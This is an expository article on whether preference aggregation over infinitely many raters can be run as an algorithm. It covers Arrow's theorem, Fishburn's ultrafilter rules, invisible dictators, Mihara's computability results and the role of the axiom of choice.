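# Can preference aggregation over infinitely many raters be executed as an algorithm?

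## Raters, aggregation rules and what counts as executing one

Preference aggregation combines many rankings of the same alternatives into one. A rater is any person or thing that supplies one of those rankings. Elections combine voters' rankings of candidates, and developers of AI systems combine people's comparisons of a system's outputs. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many raters and at least three alternatives, any rule that meets a few modest conditions must have a dictator, a rater whose strict preferences the outcome always follows. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that this conclusion need not hold with infinitely many raters. In that case, some rules built on mathematical objects called ultrafilters meet the same conditions and have no dictator.

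A rule for infinitely many raters can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator, but Mihara (1997) proved in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability* that no program can execute such a rule on electorates that programs describe. Many other rules do run on populations of unlimited size. Some replace the full list of rankings with other information, such as the share of raters who hold each ranking or a random sample. Others give up one of Arrow's conditions.

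### Arrow's conditions

Suppose three raters rank three alternatives, A, B and C. The table shows two possible sets of rankings, best alternative first, both from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

| Rater | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

A profile lists every rater's ranking, so each column is a profile. If the majority settles each pair in the first column, A beats B because raters 1 and 3 prefer it, and B beats C because raters 1 and 2 prefer it. A should then rank above C, but raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no alternative is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

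A social welfare function is a rule that turns every admissible profile into one social ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three raters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. If all of these are admissible, a social welfare function must return a ranking for each. Pairwise majority voting doesn't return a ranking for the profile in the first column of the table, so it is not a social welfare function on this domain.

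Arrow asked what else a rule should satisfy. In the form now standard, his conditions are these:

- Unanimity: if every rater prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- Independence: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how the raters rank x against y.
- No dictator: there is no single rater d such that, in every profile and for every pair x and y, society prefers x to y whenever d does.

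Independence is the demanding condition, as the table's two columns show. In both profiles, rater 1 prefers A to C, while raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Only the position of B changes, so independence requires the same social ranking of A and C in both. The Borda count gives an alternative one point each time a rater ranks it above another alternative. In the first profile, A, B and C all score 3. In the second, B scores 4, C scores 3 and A scores 2. C has moved from a tie with A to above A, though no rater changed their mind about A and C. The Borda count always yields a ranking, but it violates independence.

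*Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2024) states Arrow's theorem for a nonempty finite set of raters and a finite set of at least three alternatives, with every possible profile admissible. Under these conditions, every social welfare function that satisfies unanimity and independence has a dictator. The difficulty disappears with only two alternatives, since a cycle needs at least three.

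The technical term "dictator" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whoever is closest. Under majority voting, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so society's preferences always follow his, even though he only copies others. He meets the definition of a dictator only because the domain excludes every profile in which he stands alone. Arrow's domain includes those profiles. So do the narrower domains that Mihara uses for programs, because a program can easily describe an electorate in which rater 17 prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. On such a domain, the term fits because a dictator prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

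Any aggregation rule for a fixed finite set of raters and a fixed finite set of alternatives is computable, because a table with one row per profile (2,197 rows in the example) can list all its outputs. Mihara points out that this is why social choice theorists could ignore computability for so long. With infinitely many raters, no such table is possible, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies.

### Where infinitely many raters come from

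Eastaugh notes that mathematical economists widely use infinite "societies", for instance to model large economies, while granting that they look implausible at first sight. For the present question, the more interesting cases are those where the raters are not separate living people.

Mihara constructs an infinite set of raters from finitely many people. In this construction, a group must choose a policy before anyone knows which of infinitely many states of the world will occur, and each person may rank the policies differently depending on the state. Mihara treats person j's ranking in state s as that of a separate rater, (j, s). Finitely many people and a countable infinity of states (one for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on) therefore give a countable infinity of raters.

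His example is an invented drug regulator that must adopt a policy for a new medicine. The alternatives include "prescription only" and "experimental use only on nonhumans". The regulator consults experts, who hesitate to answer because too much about the medicine is unknown. So it specifies conditions, or states, on which they can base their opinions. One state might specify the benefits of a dozen years of research if the regulator allows only experimental use, and the number of human lives lost over a decade if it is permissive. If there are three experts, numbered 0 to 2, rater (j, s), meaning expert j in state s, can take the number 3s + j. An expert cannot fill in infinitely many ballots, but she can cover them all with a finite rule, such as prescription only wherever the projected loss exceeds a thousand lives and unrestricted sale otherwise.

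Mihara sees two advantages in this arrangement. The experts need not estimate how probable the states are, and nobody has to compare the strength of preferences across states. A regulator might well see the first as a drawback, since the probability of a disaster seems relevant to drug policy.

The condition against dictators also protects less here than it appears to, because it forbids following one expert's opinion about one state but not following one expert across all states. Under any social welfare function that satisfies unanimity and independence, if the raters are divided into finitely many groups, exactly one group is decisive, meaning that society prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do. The proof uses ultrafilters. If each group consists of one expert's selves in all the different states, then one expert gets her way on every pair that she ranks the same in all states.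 Arrow's definition does not count her as a dictator because she is infinitely many raters. Mihara (1999), in *Arrow’s Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, defends rules that let a small part of the electorate decide. He interprets such a rule as ignoring states that are unlikely to occur, and suggests that it might serve as one component of a more appealing rule. That is a fair defence of ignoring states, but it does not justify overruling the other two experts.

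Future generations are another infinite electorate if there is no last one. A national government weighing policies with long-run effects might want to count everyone who will ever live. Mihara suggests giving each person a number whose leading digit encodes sex, with other digits encoding economic or social class. Since the government has to imagine these people's preferences, he argues that it should be able to describe what it imagines, which is his reason for admitting only profiles that a program can describe.

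The raters need not be people. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposed an election to settle which of two artificial agents is more intelligent, with test environments as the voters. An environment is a function that takes the agent's actions so far and returns a numerical reward and a new observation. If agent A collects more total reward than agent B in some environment, that environment ranks "A is more intelligent" first, "equally intelligent" second and "B is more intelligent" third. A win by 10,000 points counts the same as a win by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by observing that anyone can rescale an environment's rewards without changing anything else about it.

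In this election, a dictator would be one environment whose verdict always prevails, and Alexander shows why that would be a poor test of intelligence. For any environment and any agent A, one can record the actions A takes there and build an agent B that replays them regardless of what it observes. B earns exactly as much as A, so on a single test every agent, however capable, ties with one that ignores its observations. The same trick does not work on all environments at once, which is a good reason to use many of them. Arrow's theorem would apply if there were finitely many, but with infinitely many a comparison without a dictator exists, and Alexander proves several theorems about how such comparisons behave. He notes that environments, unlike Arrow's voters, cannot vote in every possible combination across different contests, so Arrow's framework might miss other solutions. He also describes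 his comparisons as purely theoretical and of no use for concrete computation.

### What it takes to execute a rule

A social welfare function assigns one social ranking to each profile. This assignment can be definite even if no one has a way to work it out. Executing the rule means working out the ranking it assigns to a given profile. Mihara uses the usual informal notion of an algorithm, in which a finite list of instructions turns a symbolic input into a symbolic output in finitely many steps, exactly and without chance. An aggregation rule therefore needs a finite input, since nobody can supply an infinite list. It also needs a finite program that halts with an answer, which must be the same whoever runs it.

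Alan Turing made the notion of executing a rule precise in 1936 with the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. Logicians accept Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following instructions. A proof that no program can execute a rule therefore holds however fast the computer is and however much memory it has.

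Mihara gives three reasons why an aggregation rule should be computable. First, the familiar methods, such as majority rule and the Borda count, are all algorithms. Second, Arrow called a social welfare function a "process or rule" and a "procedure", which suggests that he had something executable in mind. The third reason is normative. An algorithm leaves no room for the personal judgement of the authority that applies it, and anyone who repeats the computation gets the same result. Mihara concludes that computability formalises due process.

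If no program executes a rule, then any official who claims to apply it must, for some profiles, either give no answer or give one that no set of instructions produced. But computability does not guarantee due process, since "copy the ranking of rater 0" is trivial to compute and nobody would call it due process.

Mihara requires a program that is right about every electorate a program can describe, even though no institution will ever face more than finitely many and a finite table of answers would cover those. Without a general procedure, whoever writes the table can learn which entries to include only by waiting for the cases and deciding them as they come. Due process exists to remove that discretion. Arrow considered many profiles for a similar reason, because people choose the procedure before they know what the preferences will be.

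### Three kinds of input

Whether a rule is executable depends on what the program receives. Suppose raters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the even-numbered ones prefer x to y while the odd-numbered ones prefer y to x. A program can receive this electorate in at least three ways, which lead to different results.

The program might read ballots one at a time, each giving a preference for x or y. It can read any ballot, but if it halts, it has read only finitely many. Its answer must then be correct for every electorate that matches this one on those ballots, including electorates in which everyone else prefers y. Such a program can execute a rule that copies rater 17's preference, but not a rule whose result still depends on the unread ballots however many it has read.

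Alternatively, the program might receive a finite description of the whole electorate, such as "even numbers prefer x, odd numbers prefer y", which specifies the ballots of infinitely many raters. Mihara works in this setting. He calls any set of raters a coalition and admits only the decidable coalitions, those for which some program can determine from any rater's number whether that rater belongs. A profile is admissible if, for every pair of alternatives, the coalition of raters who prefer one to the other is decidable. Mihara chose this class as a middle course. Most coalitions have no finite description, because there are uncountably many sets of raters and only countably many programs. Admitting only finite coalitions and those that omit finitely many raters would exclude the even numbers.

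Because of independence, the program needs only the raters' preferences between x and y to find society's preference between them. Three small programs are enough to describe these: one for the coalition that prefers x, one for the coalition that prefers y, and one for the indifferent raters. Any two of them determine the third. However, the raters' preferences must follow a describable pattern, and Mihara concedes that this can look unreasonable because it ties different raters' preferences together. The requirement is sensible when the raters are one expert's opinions about different states, but it is hard to defend when they are an infinite sequence of strangers who make up their own minds.

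Finally, the program might draw raters at random and use their ballots to estimate how opinion divides. This changes the question to one about shares of a population. The estimate can be wrong with some probability, and two runs can give different results unless someone records the draws. Sampling also needs a probability distribution over the raters, which an infinite list does not supply. No distribution gives raters 0, 1, 2 and so on an equal chance, because the chances would sum to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. In the example, the natural claim that half the raters prefer x depends on the order of the list.

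### Programs as numbers, and the halting problem

A program that receives a description of an electorate takes other programs as input. Logicians handle this by numbering programs. The text of a program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all programs in a fixed order, with shorter texts first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order. A program's code is its place in this list. Converting text to code and back is mechanical. There is a universal program that takes a code and an input, recovers the program with that code and runs it on the input.

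Mihara represents an electorate's view of x and y as a single number by combining the codes of the three small programs. The formula (a² + 2ab + b² + 3a + b)/2 assigns a different number to each pair of numbers (a, b). The pair (1, 2), for instance, becomes 7. Applying the formula twice combines three codes into one.

Any coalition that has a code has infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that anyone can keep padding a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again, without changing what the program computes. For example, "n is even" and "n + 5 − 5 is even" have different codes but pick out the same raters, so a program that executes an aggregation rule has to return the same verdict for both.

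A person can read a program's text without knowing what the program does. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to write a program H that takes any program P and any input I, and outputs 1 if P eventually stops when run on I and 0 if P runs forever. H must always stop. It cannot simply run P on I and wait, because if P runs forever, there is no point at which H could safely give up and output 0.

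Turing proved in 1936 that no such H exists. UC Santa Cruz's teaching note *The Halting Problem* sets out the argument. If H existed, we could use it to write a program Z that takes the text of a program P and runs H on the pair (P, P) to determine whether P stops when given its own text. If H outputs 0, Z outputs 1 and stops. If H outputs 1, Z loops forever. When Z runs on its own text, it must either stop or loop. If it stops, H must have output 0 for (Z, Z), which means that Z does not stop. If it loops, H must have output 1, which means that Z stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

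The proof uses H only to determine whether a program stops when run on its own text, so no program can answer even that narrower question in every case. In lecture notes from the University of Hamburg, K is the set of codes of programs that stop when given their own code. K is the usual starting point for showing that other problems are unsolvable. If a program's code belongs to K, running the program on that code will eventually confirm it, but if the code doesn't belong, no amount of running will show that. Turing's proof rules out a single program that gets every case right, though people can often settle particular cases by studying the program's text.

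## How an infinite set of raters escapes Arrow's theorem

An Arrow rule here is a social welfare function that satisfies unanimity and independence. A coalition of raters is decisive if, for every pair of alternatives, the rule ranks one strictly above the other whenever all the coalition's members do. A dictator is a rater who is decisive alone. Kirman and Sondermann (1972) proved in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* that with at least three alternatives, the decisive coalitions of an Arrow rule form an ultrafilter.

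An ultrafilter is a family of coalitions that count as "large". It meets four conditions:

- The set of all raters is large and the empty set is not.
- Any coalition that includes a large coalition is large.
- The raters common to two large coalitions form a large coalition.
- For every coalition, either it or its complement (everyone else) is large.

A coalition and its complement can't both be large, because they have no members in common and the empty set is not large. The simplest ultrafilter consists of all coalitions that contain one particular rater, say rater 17. If these are the decisive coalitions, rater 17 is a dictator. A free ultrafilter is one that no single rater generates this way, and it contains no finite coalition. Only infinite electorates have free ultrafilters, which is why Arrow's theorem holds for finite electorates but fails for infinite ones.

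### Winning one pair means winning every pair

The proof below follows Eastaugh, with every profile admissible. It starts from a weaker property than decisiveness. A coalition A is almost decisive for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in A prefers x and everyone outside A prefers y. One profile with this split where society prefers x to y is enough to establish that A is almost decisive, because independence requires the same result in every other profile with the same split.

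Suppose A is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be a third alternative. Consider the profile in which members of A rank x, y, z (best first) and everyone else ranks y, z, x. Society prefers x to y because A is almost decisive for that pair. It prefers y to z because every rater does. Social rankings are transitive, so society prefers x to z. Only the members of A prefer x to z, so A is almost decisive for x over z as well.

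A similar profile replaces the winning alternative. Suppose members of A rank z, x, y and everyone else ranks y, z, x. All raters prefer z to x, and A secures x over y, so society prefers z to y although everyone outside A prefers y to z. Repeating these two replacements can reach any pair. For example, we can go from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, and finally to y over x.

So if a coalition prevails against everyone else on one pair in one profile, it does so on every pair in every profile. Social choice theorists call this the contagion lemma or the spread of decisiveness. It makes the rest of the proof short, because each remaining step needs only one well-chosen profile.

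### Why the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter

By unanimity, the set of all raters is almost decisive and the empty set is not. To check the condition on larger coalitions, suppose A is almost decisive and B contains A. Let members of A rank x, y, z, let the other members of B rank y, x, z, and let everyone outside B rank y, z, x. Society prefers x to y because A does and everyone else disagrees. It prefers y to z by unanimity, so it also prefers x to z. Only the members of B prefer x to z, so B is almost decisive.

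The step for intersections needs four groups. Suppose A and B are both almost decisive, and consider this profile:

| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In both A and B | z, x, y |
| In A only | x, y, z |
| In B only | y, z, x |
| In neither | y, x, z |

Everyone in A prefers x to y and everyone outside A prefers y to x, so society prefers x to y. Everyone in B prefers z to x and everyone outside B prefers x to z, so society prefers z to x. By transitivity, society prefers z to y. Only the raters in both A and B (the first row) prefer z to y, and everyone else prefers y to z. Society's preference matches theirs against everyone else's, so the overlap of A and B is almost decisive.

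The first three rows form Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of single raters. A and B each decide one pair, so transitivity requires society to prefer z to y, which breaks the cycle. If A and B had no members in common, the first row would be empty and every rater would prefer y to z, so this social preference would violate unanimity. Two almost decisive coalitions therefore always overlap.

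To show that either A or its complement is almost decisive, suppose members of A rank y, z, x and everyone else ranks x, y, z. By unanimity, society prefers y to z. It must then also prefer y to x or x to z, because if x were at least as good as y and z at least as good as x, then z would be at least as good as y. If society prefers y to x, A is almost decisive, because only members of A have that preference. If society prefers x to z, the complement of A is almost decisive, because only raters outside A have that preference.

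An almost decisive coalition prevails when everyone else opposes it, but a decisive coalition must also prevail when the others disagree among themselves or are indifferent. Independence doesn't guarantee this, because it allows the social ranking of x and y to change when raters' opinions on x and y change. So suppose everyone in an almost decisive coalition A prefers x to y, and the others hold any views. Suppose also that raters who prefer x to y rank a third option z so that their order is x, z, y; those who prefer y to x rank y, z, x; and those who are indifferent tie x and y above z.

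The raters who prefer x to y include A, so they form an almost decisive coalition. They prefer z to y and everyone else prefers y to z, so society prefers z to y. Adding the raters who are indifferent between x and y gives a larger almost decisive coalition, whose members all prefer x to z while everyone else prefers z to x. Society therefore prefers x to z, and hence x to y. Introducing z changed no rater's view of x and y, so by independence society also prefers x to y in the original profile. Every almost decisive coalition is therefore decisive, and the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter.

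### Arrow's theorem as the finite case

If the raters are divided into finitely many groups, with each rater in exactly one, then exactly one group is decisive under an Arrow rule. If none were decisive, the complement of each group would be, and so would the intersection of those complements. But that intersection is empty because every rater belongs to a group, and the empty set can't be decisive. Two groups can't both be decisive because they don't overlap.

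If there are finitely many raters, we can put each one in a separate group. One of these groups is decisive, so its only member is a dictator, as Arrow's theorem states.

This argument fails with infinitely many raters because an ultrafilter is only guaranteed to contain the intersection of finitely many of its coalitions. For example, "everyone except rater 0", "everyone except rater 1" and so on can all be decisive. No rater belongs to all of these coalitions, but this causes no contradiction, because reaching the empty set would take infinitely many intersections.

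*Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) gives a related rule. When applied to finitely many people, the rule selects the preference of the last person, who is therefore a dictator. An infinite population has no last member, so the same rule has no dictator.

### Building a rule from a free ultrafilter

Conversely, a free ultrafilter on an infinite set of raters defines a rule without a dictator. For any pair x and y, the raters divide into those who prefer x, those who prefer y and those who are indifferent. Exactly one of these three coalitions belongs to the ultrafilter, and society adopts its view.

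The result is a ranking because it compares every pair and is transitive. To see that it is transitive, suppose society ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Then the raters who rank x at least as high as y form a large coalition, and so do those who rank y at least as high as z. The raters in both coalitions also form a large coalition. Each of them has a transitive ranking and so ranks x at least as high as z. Any coalition that contains a large coalition is itself large, so all the raters who rank x at least as high as z form a large coalition, and society ranks x at least as high as z.

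Unanimity holds because the set of all raters is large, and independence holds because the rule uses only opinions on x and y. No rater d is a dictator. If d prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, the coalition containing only d is finite and therefore not large, so society prefers y to x.

Suppose the raters whose numbers are divisible by 3 rank A, B, C, those whose numbers leave remainder 1 rank B, C, A, and those whose numbers leave remainder 2 rank C, A, B. Measured by share of the list, two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so majority rule produces a cycle, as it did with three raters. The ultrafilter rule produces a ranking because exactly one of the three groups is large, and society copies that group's ranking. The same happens in every profile with three alternatives, because the raters fall into at most 13 groups,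 one for each possible ranking, and exactly one of these groups is large. The rule never produces a compromise between the groups' rankings, as the Borda count can.

Fishburn published this possibility theorem in 1970. Eastaugh notes that Julian Blau apparently knew the result in 1960 but never published his proof. Fishburn worked with probability measures, and Kirman and Sondermann credit Don Brown with observing that these measures define free ultrafilters. The ultrafilter consists of the large coalitions, which have measure 1, and every other coalition has measure 0.

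The backward construction starts from a free ultrafilter. The cofinite coalitions, which contain all but finitely many raters, meet every condition except the last, that for every coalition, either it or its complement is included. For example, neither the even-numbered raters nor the odd-numbered raters form a cofinite coalition. Completing the ultrafilter means adding one coalition from every such pair while ensuring that any finitely many included coalitions have a rater in common. The axiom of choice guarantees that this can be done, but it does not specify which coalitions to add.

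An ultrafilter doesn't always determine the whole rule. Society must prefer x to y if every member of a decisive coalition does, but if they are all indifferent, Arrow's conditions still allow society to have a strict preference. *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras* (Mihara, 1997) describes rules with a primary dictator and a secondary one who decides the pairs on which the first is indifferent. Similar hierarchies can combine several ultrafilters. Other rules break ties with a fixed ranking that no rater supplied. *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (Konieczny, 2013) considers raters whose rankings have no ties, in which case each ultrafilter corresponds to exactly one rule.

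In 1980, T. E. Armstrong extended the analysis to electorates in which only some coalitions can form. His family of observable coalitions must contain the set of all raters, the complement of each observable coalition, and the union and intersection of any two. A profile is admissible if, for every pair of alternatives, the raters who prefer one to the other form an observable coalition. The ultrafilter argument still works because these operations produce every group in its profiles from observable coalitions. The decidable coalitions are one such family, so the theorem covers electorates described by programs.

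The family of observable coalitions should at least contain every coalition with a single member. Mihara shows that if the only observable coalitions are everyone and no one, all raters agree about everything in every admissible profile, so each meets the definition of a dictator.

### Even raters against odd raters

In the earlier electorate, even-numbered raters prefer x to y and odd-numbered raters prefer y to x. A non-dictatorial Arrow rule has to make one of these coalitions decisive, but Arrow's conditions don't determine which.

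To build a rule on which the even-numbered raters win, one starts with the cofinite coalitions and adds the coalition of even-numbered raters. Any finite number of these coalitions have infinitely many members in common, because removing finitely many raters from the even-numbered ones leaves infinitely many. The family therefore extends to a free ultrafilter that contains the coalition of even-numbered raters. Adding the odd-numbered raters instead gives another free ultrafilter and a rule on which they win. Both rules satisfy unanimity and independence, and neither has a dictator.

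When an infinite coalition has a complement of the same size, there seems to be no reason to call one of them the majority. For example, counting can't decide between the even-numbered and odd-numbered raters, because rater 0 can be paired with rater 1, rater 2 with rater 3 and so on, with nobody left over. Eastaugh reports the arbitrariness of choosing one side as a standing concern about how to interpret Fishburn's theorem.

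The choice between even and odd is only the first. Suppose the even-numbered raters are decisive. They divide into those whose numbers are multiples of 4 and those whose numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 4, and one of these groups must be decisive. That group splits in two again, and after ten divisions the decisive group contains one in every 1,024 raters along the list. The process never ends, so a designer has to make infinitely many such choices. None of them follows from Arrow's conditions, and each one fixes whose preferences prevail in every future profile.

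### The invisible dictator

If an Arrow rule has no dictator, then no finite coalition of raters is decisive. If one were, we could split the electorate into groups, with each member of that coalition alone in a group and everyone else together in another. Exactly one of these groups is decisive, and it can't be everyone else, because that group has no members in the decisive coalition. So one member of the coalition would be a dictator. Since no finite coalition is decisive, every coalition that leaves out only finitely many raters is. Eastaugh calls this the cofinite-coalitions property and proves that, for Arrow rules, it is equivalent to having no dictator.

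Eastaugh regards the property as a version of majority rule, because a cofinite coalition in an infinite electorate is clearly a majority. That seems right if only the number of raters matters. But suppose the raters are all the people who will ever live, in a population that never dies out. Only finitely many of them are born before the year 3000. If they all preferred x to y and everyone born later preferred y to x, society would prefer y. The same holds for the year 300,000. Society could therefore choose a policy that mainly affects people in the next few centuries, even if all of those people opposed it.

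The ultrafilter determines which infinite coalitions are decisive. If each rater belongs to one of finitely many economic classes, exactly one class is decisive, and if the raters are also divided into two sexes, one sex is decisive. The raters who belong to both the decisive class and the decisive sex are decisive too, and adding another category, such as blood type, narrows the group further.

The rule selects one answer to every question about raters that has finitely many possible answers. For any finite list of these questions, infinitely many raters fit all the selected answers. Together, the answers seem to describe a single rater whose preferences society follows. But no rater fits all of them, because the questions include "Is this rater number 17?" and the same question for every other number, and the selected answer is always no. Kirman and Sondermann called this missing rater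 an invisible dictator. Mathematicians can add one ideal rater to the electorate for each free ultrafilter, and the enlarged set then contains the dictator.

Kirman and Sondermann also asked whether a rule could at least prevent very small coalitions from being decisive. They considered societies in which no individual rater has any weight, and any group that has weight can be divided into groups of smaller weight. In such a society, no Arrow rule can keep the weight of decisive coalitions above a fixed positive limit. If we divide the society into 1,000 groups of equal weight, one of them is decisive, and it has a thousandth of the total weight. If we divide it into a million such groups, the decisive one has a millionth.

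### Equal treatment of raters

Konieczny stresses that Arrow's conditions don't require a rule to treat raters equally. The usual condition for equal treatment is anonymity, which requires the social ranking to stay the same when raters exchange rankings among themselves. With two or more raters, anonymity rules out a dictator, but it is a much stronger condition than non-dictatorship.

An ultrafilter rule violates anonymity. Suppose the even raters prefer x to y and the odd raters prefer y to x. Raters 0 and 1 then exchange rankings, as do raters 2 and 3, and so on. Anonymity requires society's preference to stay the same, but it reverses because whichever coalition is decisive now has the opposite preference. Mihara generalises the argument. Any infinite set divides into two coalitions of equal size, so no Arrow rule is anonymous if every profile is admissible.

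Mihara also shows that, with infinitely many raters and a restricted family of coalitions, an anonymous Arrow rule exists exactly when no observable coalition has the same size as its complement. Size here means cardinality, so two infinite coalitions have the same size if their members can be paired off. The family of finite and cofinite coalitions meets this condition. Either the coalition or its complement is then strictly larger, and a rule that follows the larger one is anonymous. But Mihara thinks such a restriction trivialises the problem, since it removes every case in which the majority is unclear. The coalitions whose membership a program can decide include the even numbers, which have the same size as their complement, so no Arrow rule for this family is anonymous.

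Requiring a rule to give the same result after infinitely many raters exchange rankings at once may seem odd. Mihara considers a weaker condition that allows exchanges only among finitely many raters, and remarks that every non-dictatorial Arrow rule satisfies it. This is right if no rater has ties, because a finite exchange changes each coalition by only finitely many members and can't make a large coalition small. But if raters can have ties, his hierarchical rules can violate the condition. Suppose a free ultrafilter decides first and rater 17 breaks any ties that remain. If rater 17 prefers x to y, rater 18 prefers y to x and everyone else is indifferent, society prefers x. If those two raters exchange rankings, society prefers y.

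Excluding only exotic exchanges does not help much either, because a short program can carry out the exchange of neighbours above, which turns every decidable coalition into another decidable coalition.

A stronger unanimity condition sharpens the conflict. Suppose society must prefer x to y whenever at least one rater does and nobody prefers y to x, and suppose everyone except raters 17 and 18 is indifferent between all the alternatives. On these profiles the rule in effect combines two rankings and satisfies unanimity and independence, so by Arrow's theorem for two raters, one of the two always prevails over the other. The rule therefore fails to treat even two raters equally, however many others there are. More generally, unanimity and anonymity each come in several versions when the population is infinite, and *Unanimity, anonymity, and infinite population* (Cato, 2017) gives possibility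 results for some combinations and impossibility results for others.

Neutrality, the equal treatment of alternatives, is easier to secure. It requires that if raters compare x with y in one profile exactly as they compare v with w in another, society must rank x against y in the first as it ranks v against w in the second. The rule built from a single ultrafilter is neutral because it depends only on whether a coalition is large, not on which alternatives are being compared. Hierarchies of ultrafilters are also neutral. A rule that breaks ties with a fixed ranking is not, since it favours x over y even when every rater is indifferent. Mihara points out that neutrality is useful in practice because a planner can apply one procedure to all pairs, while independence alone might require a separate procedure for each.

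Measuring coalitions by asymptotic density, the share of the first n raters who belong as n grows, would treat the even and odd raters alike. Each group has density one half, so neither outvotes the other. *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population* (Fey, 2002) uses this measure to study majority rule with infinitely many raters. It compares three versions of anonymity and adopts one called bounded anonymity. But majority rule by density is not an Arrow rule for three alternatives, because the example with remainders 0, 1 and 2 produces a cycle.

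### Ignoring people and ignoring states

Critics regard ultrafilter rules as oligarchies because they can let a thousandth of the electorate overrule everyone else. Even if that thousandth has infinitely many members, this seems little better than dictatorship. In his 1999 paper, Mihara accepts the description. He agrees with the economists Luc Lauwers and Luc Van Liedekerke that a coalition's membership of an ultrafilter is a poor guide to whether it contains almost everyone. But he denies that a good social choice must always follow almost all of the raters, particularly when they aren't separate human beings. He therefore defends such a rule on the grounds that it ignores only unlikely states of the world.

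The argument has some force, because ignoring a state of the world does not wrong it, and a regulator deciding on a new medicine may reasonably disregard far-fetched scenarios. However, it works only if the states the rule ignores are unlikely.

Suppose the drug regulator has three experts and states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where state 0 has probability 1/2 and each later state is half as likely as the one before. The first ten states then have a combined probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Three experts in ten states make 30 raters, which is a finite coalition. If all three experts prefer "prescription only" in those ten states and unrestricted sale in all the others, a non-dictatorial Arrow rule chooses unrestricted sale, even though the states in which the experts prefer it have a combined probability of only about 0.1%.

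Whenever the probabilities of a countable list of states add up to 1, finitely many states account for 99% of the probability, or any other share below 100%. Everyone else can overrule the finitely many experts in those states. Mihara's defence is therefore backwards for every ordinary probability distribution over his states.

A defender could give up ordinary distributions and use a measure like Fishburn's, which assigns probability 1 to each large set of states and 0 to every single state. The ignored states then have probability 0, but only because the ultrafilter excludes them. Someone who held such beliefs would be certain that the true state is not state 0, not state 1, and so on for every state in the list. The regulator could instead avoid probabilities altogether, but then nobody could claim that the ignored states are unlikely.

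The remaining rule follows only one of the three experts, and only her opinions about an infinite set of states whose total probability can be arbitrarily small. A regulator who wanted opinions about the most likely states, those that make up 99% of the probability, to prevail would have to make a finite coalition decisive. By the argument for finite coalitions, one member of that coalition would then be a dictator, so a single expert's opinion about a single state would settle every question on which she was not indifferent in that state.

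## Why the rule for unrestricted electorates depends on the axiom of choice

In an unrestricted electorate, raters can hold any combination of rankings, so every set of raters is a possible coalition. A non-dictatorial Arrow rule then needs a free ultrafilter on these coalitions. The proof that one exists relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't produce one. *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy* (Litak, 2018) restates the axiom as the claim that, for any family of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Under the axiom, this set exists even if nobody can say what is in it.

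### An existence proof without a construction

The axiom is unnecessary when we can state a rule for choosing. If every set in the family consists of whole numbers, the rule "take the smallest" is enough. An ultrafilter requires choosing one coalition from each pair of complements, and the obvious rules fail. "Take the coalition that contains rater 0" settles every pair, but it makes rater 0 a dictator. "Take the coalition with the larger share of the list" cannot decide between the even-numbered and odd-numbered raters, and it can produce cycles.

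One standard proof orders all the coalitions, includes the cofinite ones at the start, and then considers the others in order. It adds a coalition if every finite selection of included coalitions would still have infinitely many raters in common, and otherwise leaves it out. The earlier decisions determine each later one, so only the ordering is arbitrary. There are uncountably many coalitions, so they can't all be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof instead needs an ordering in which every non-empty collection of coalitions has a first member. The axiom of choice implies that such an ordering exists but doesn't specify one.

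Litak criticises Fishburn's 1970 paper on this point. Fishburn mentions Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, in the proof, but says in the introduction only that Arrow's conditions become compatible when the set of voters is infinite. A reader could conclude that having infinitely many voters is enough to make the conditions compatible, without the axiom of choice.

### How much choice the theorem needs

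ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without the axiom of choice, and ZFC is ZF with the axiom added. Eastaugh states that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent over ZF to the existence of a free ultrafilter on every infinite set, which means that ZF alone is enough to derive either statement from the other. The decisive coalitions of a non-dictatorial Arrow rule form a free ultrafilter, and a free ultrafilter yields such a rule. Brunner and Mihara (2000), in *Arrow's Theorem, Weglorz' Models and the Axiom of Choice*, confirm that neither step uses the axiom of choice.

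ZF doesn't prove that these ultrafilters exist, and their existence doesn't imply the full axiom of choice, so Fishburn's theorem needs more than ZF but less than ZFC. It also needs more than the axiom of dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of choices that may each depend on earlier ones. Litak notes that ZF with dependent choice still doesn't settle whether free ultrafilters exist.

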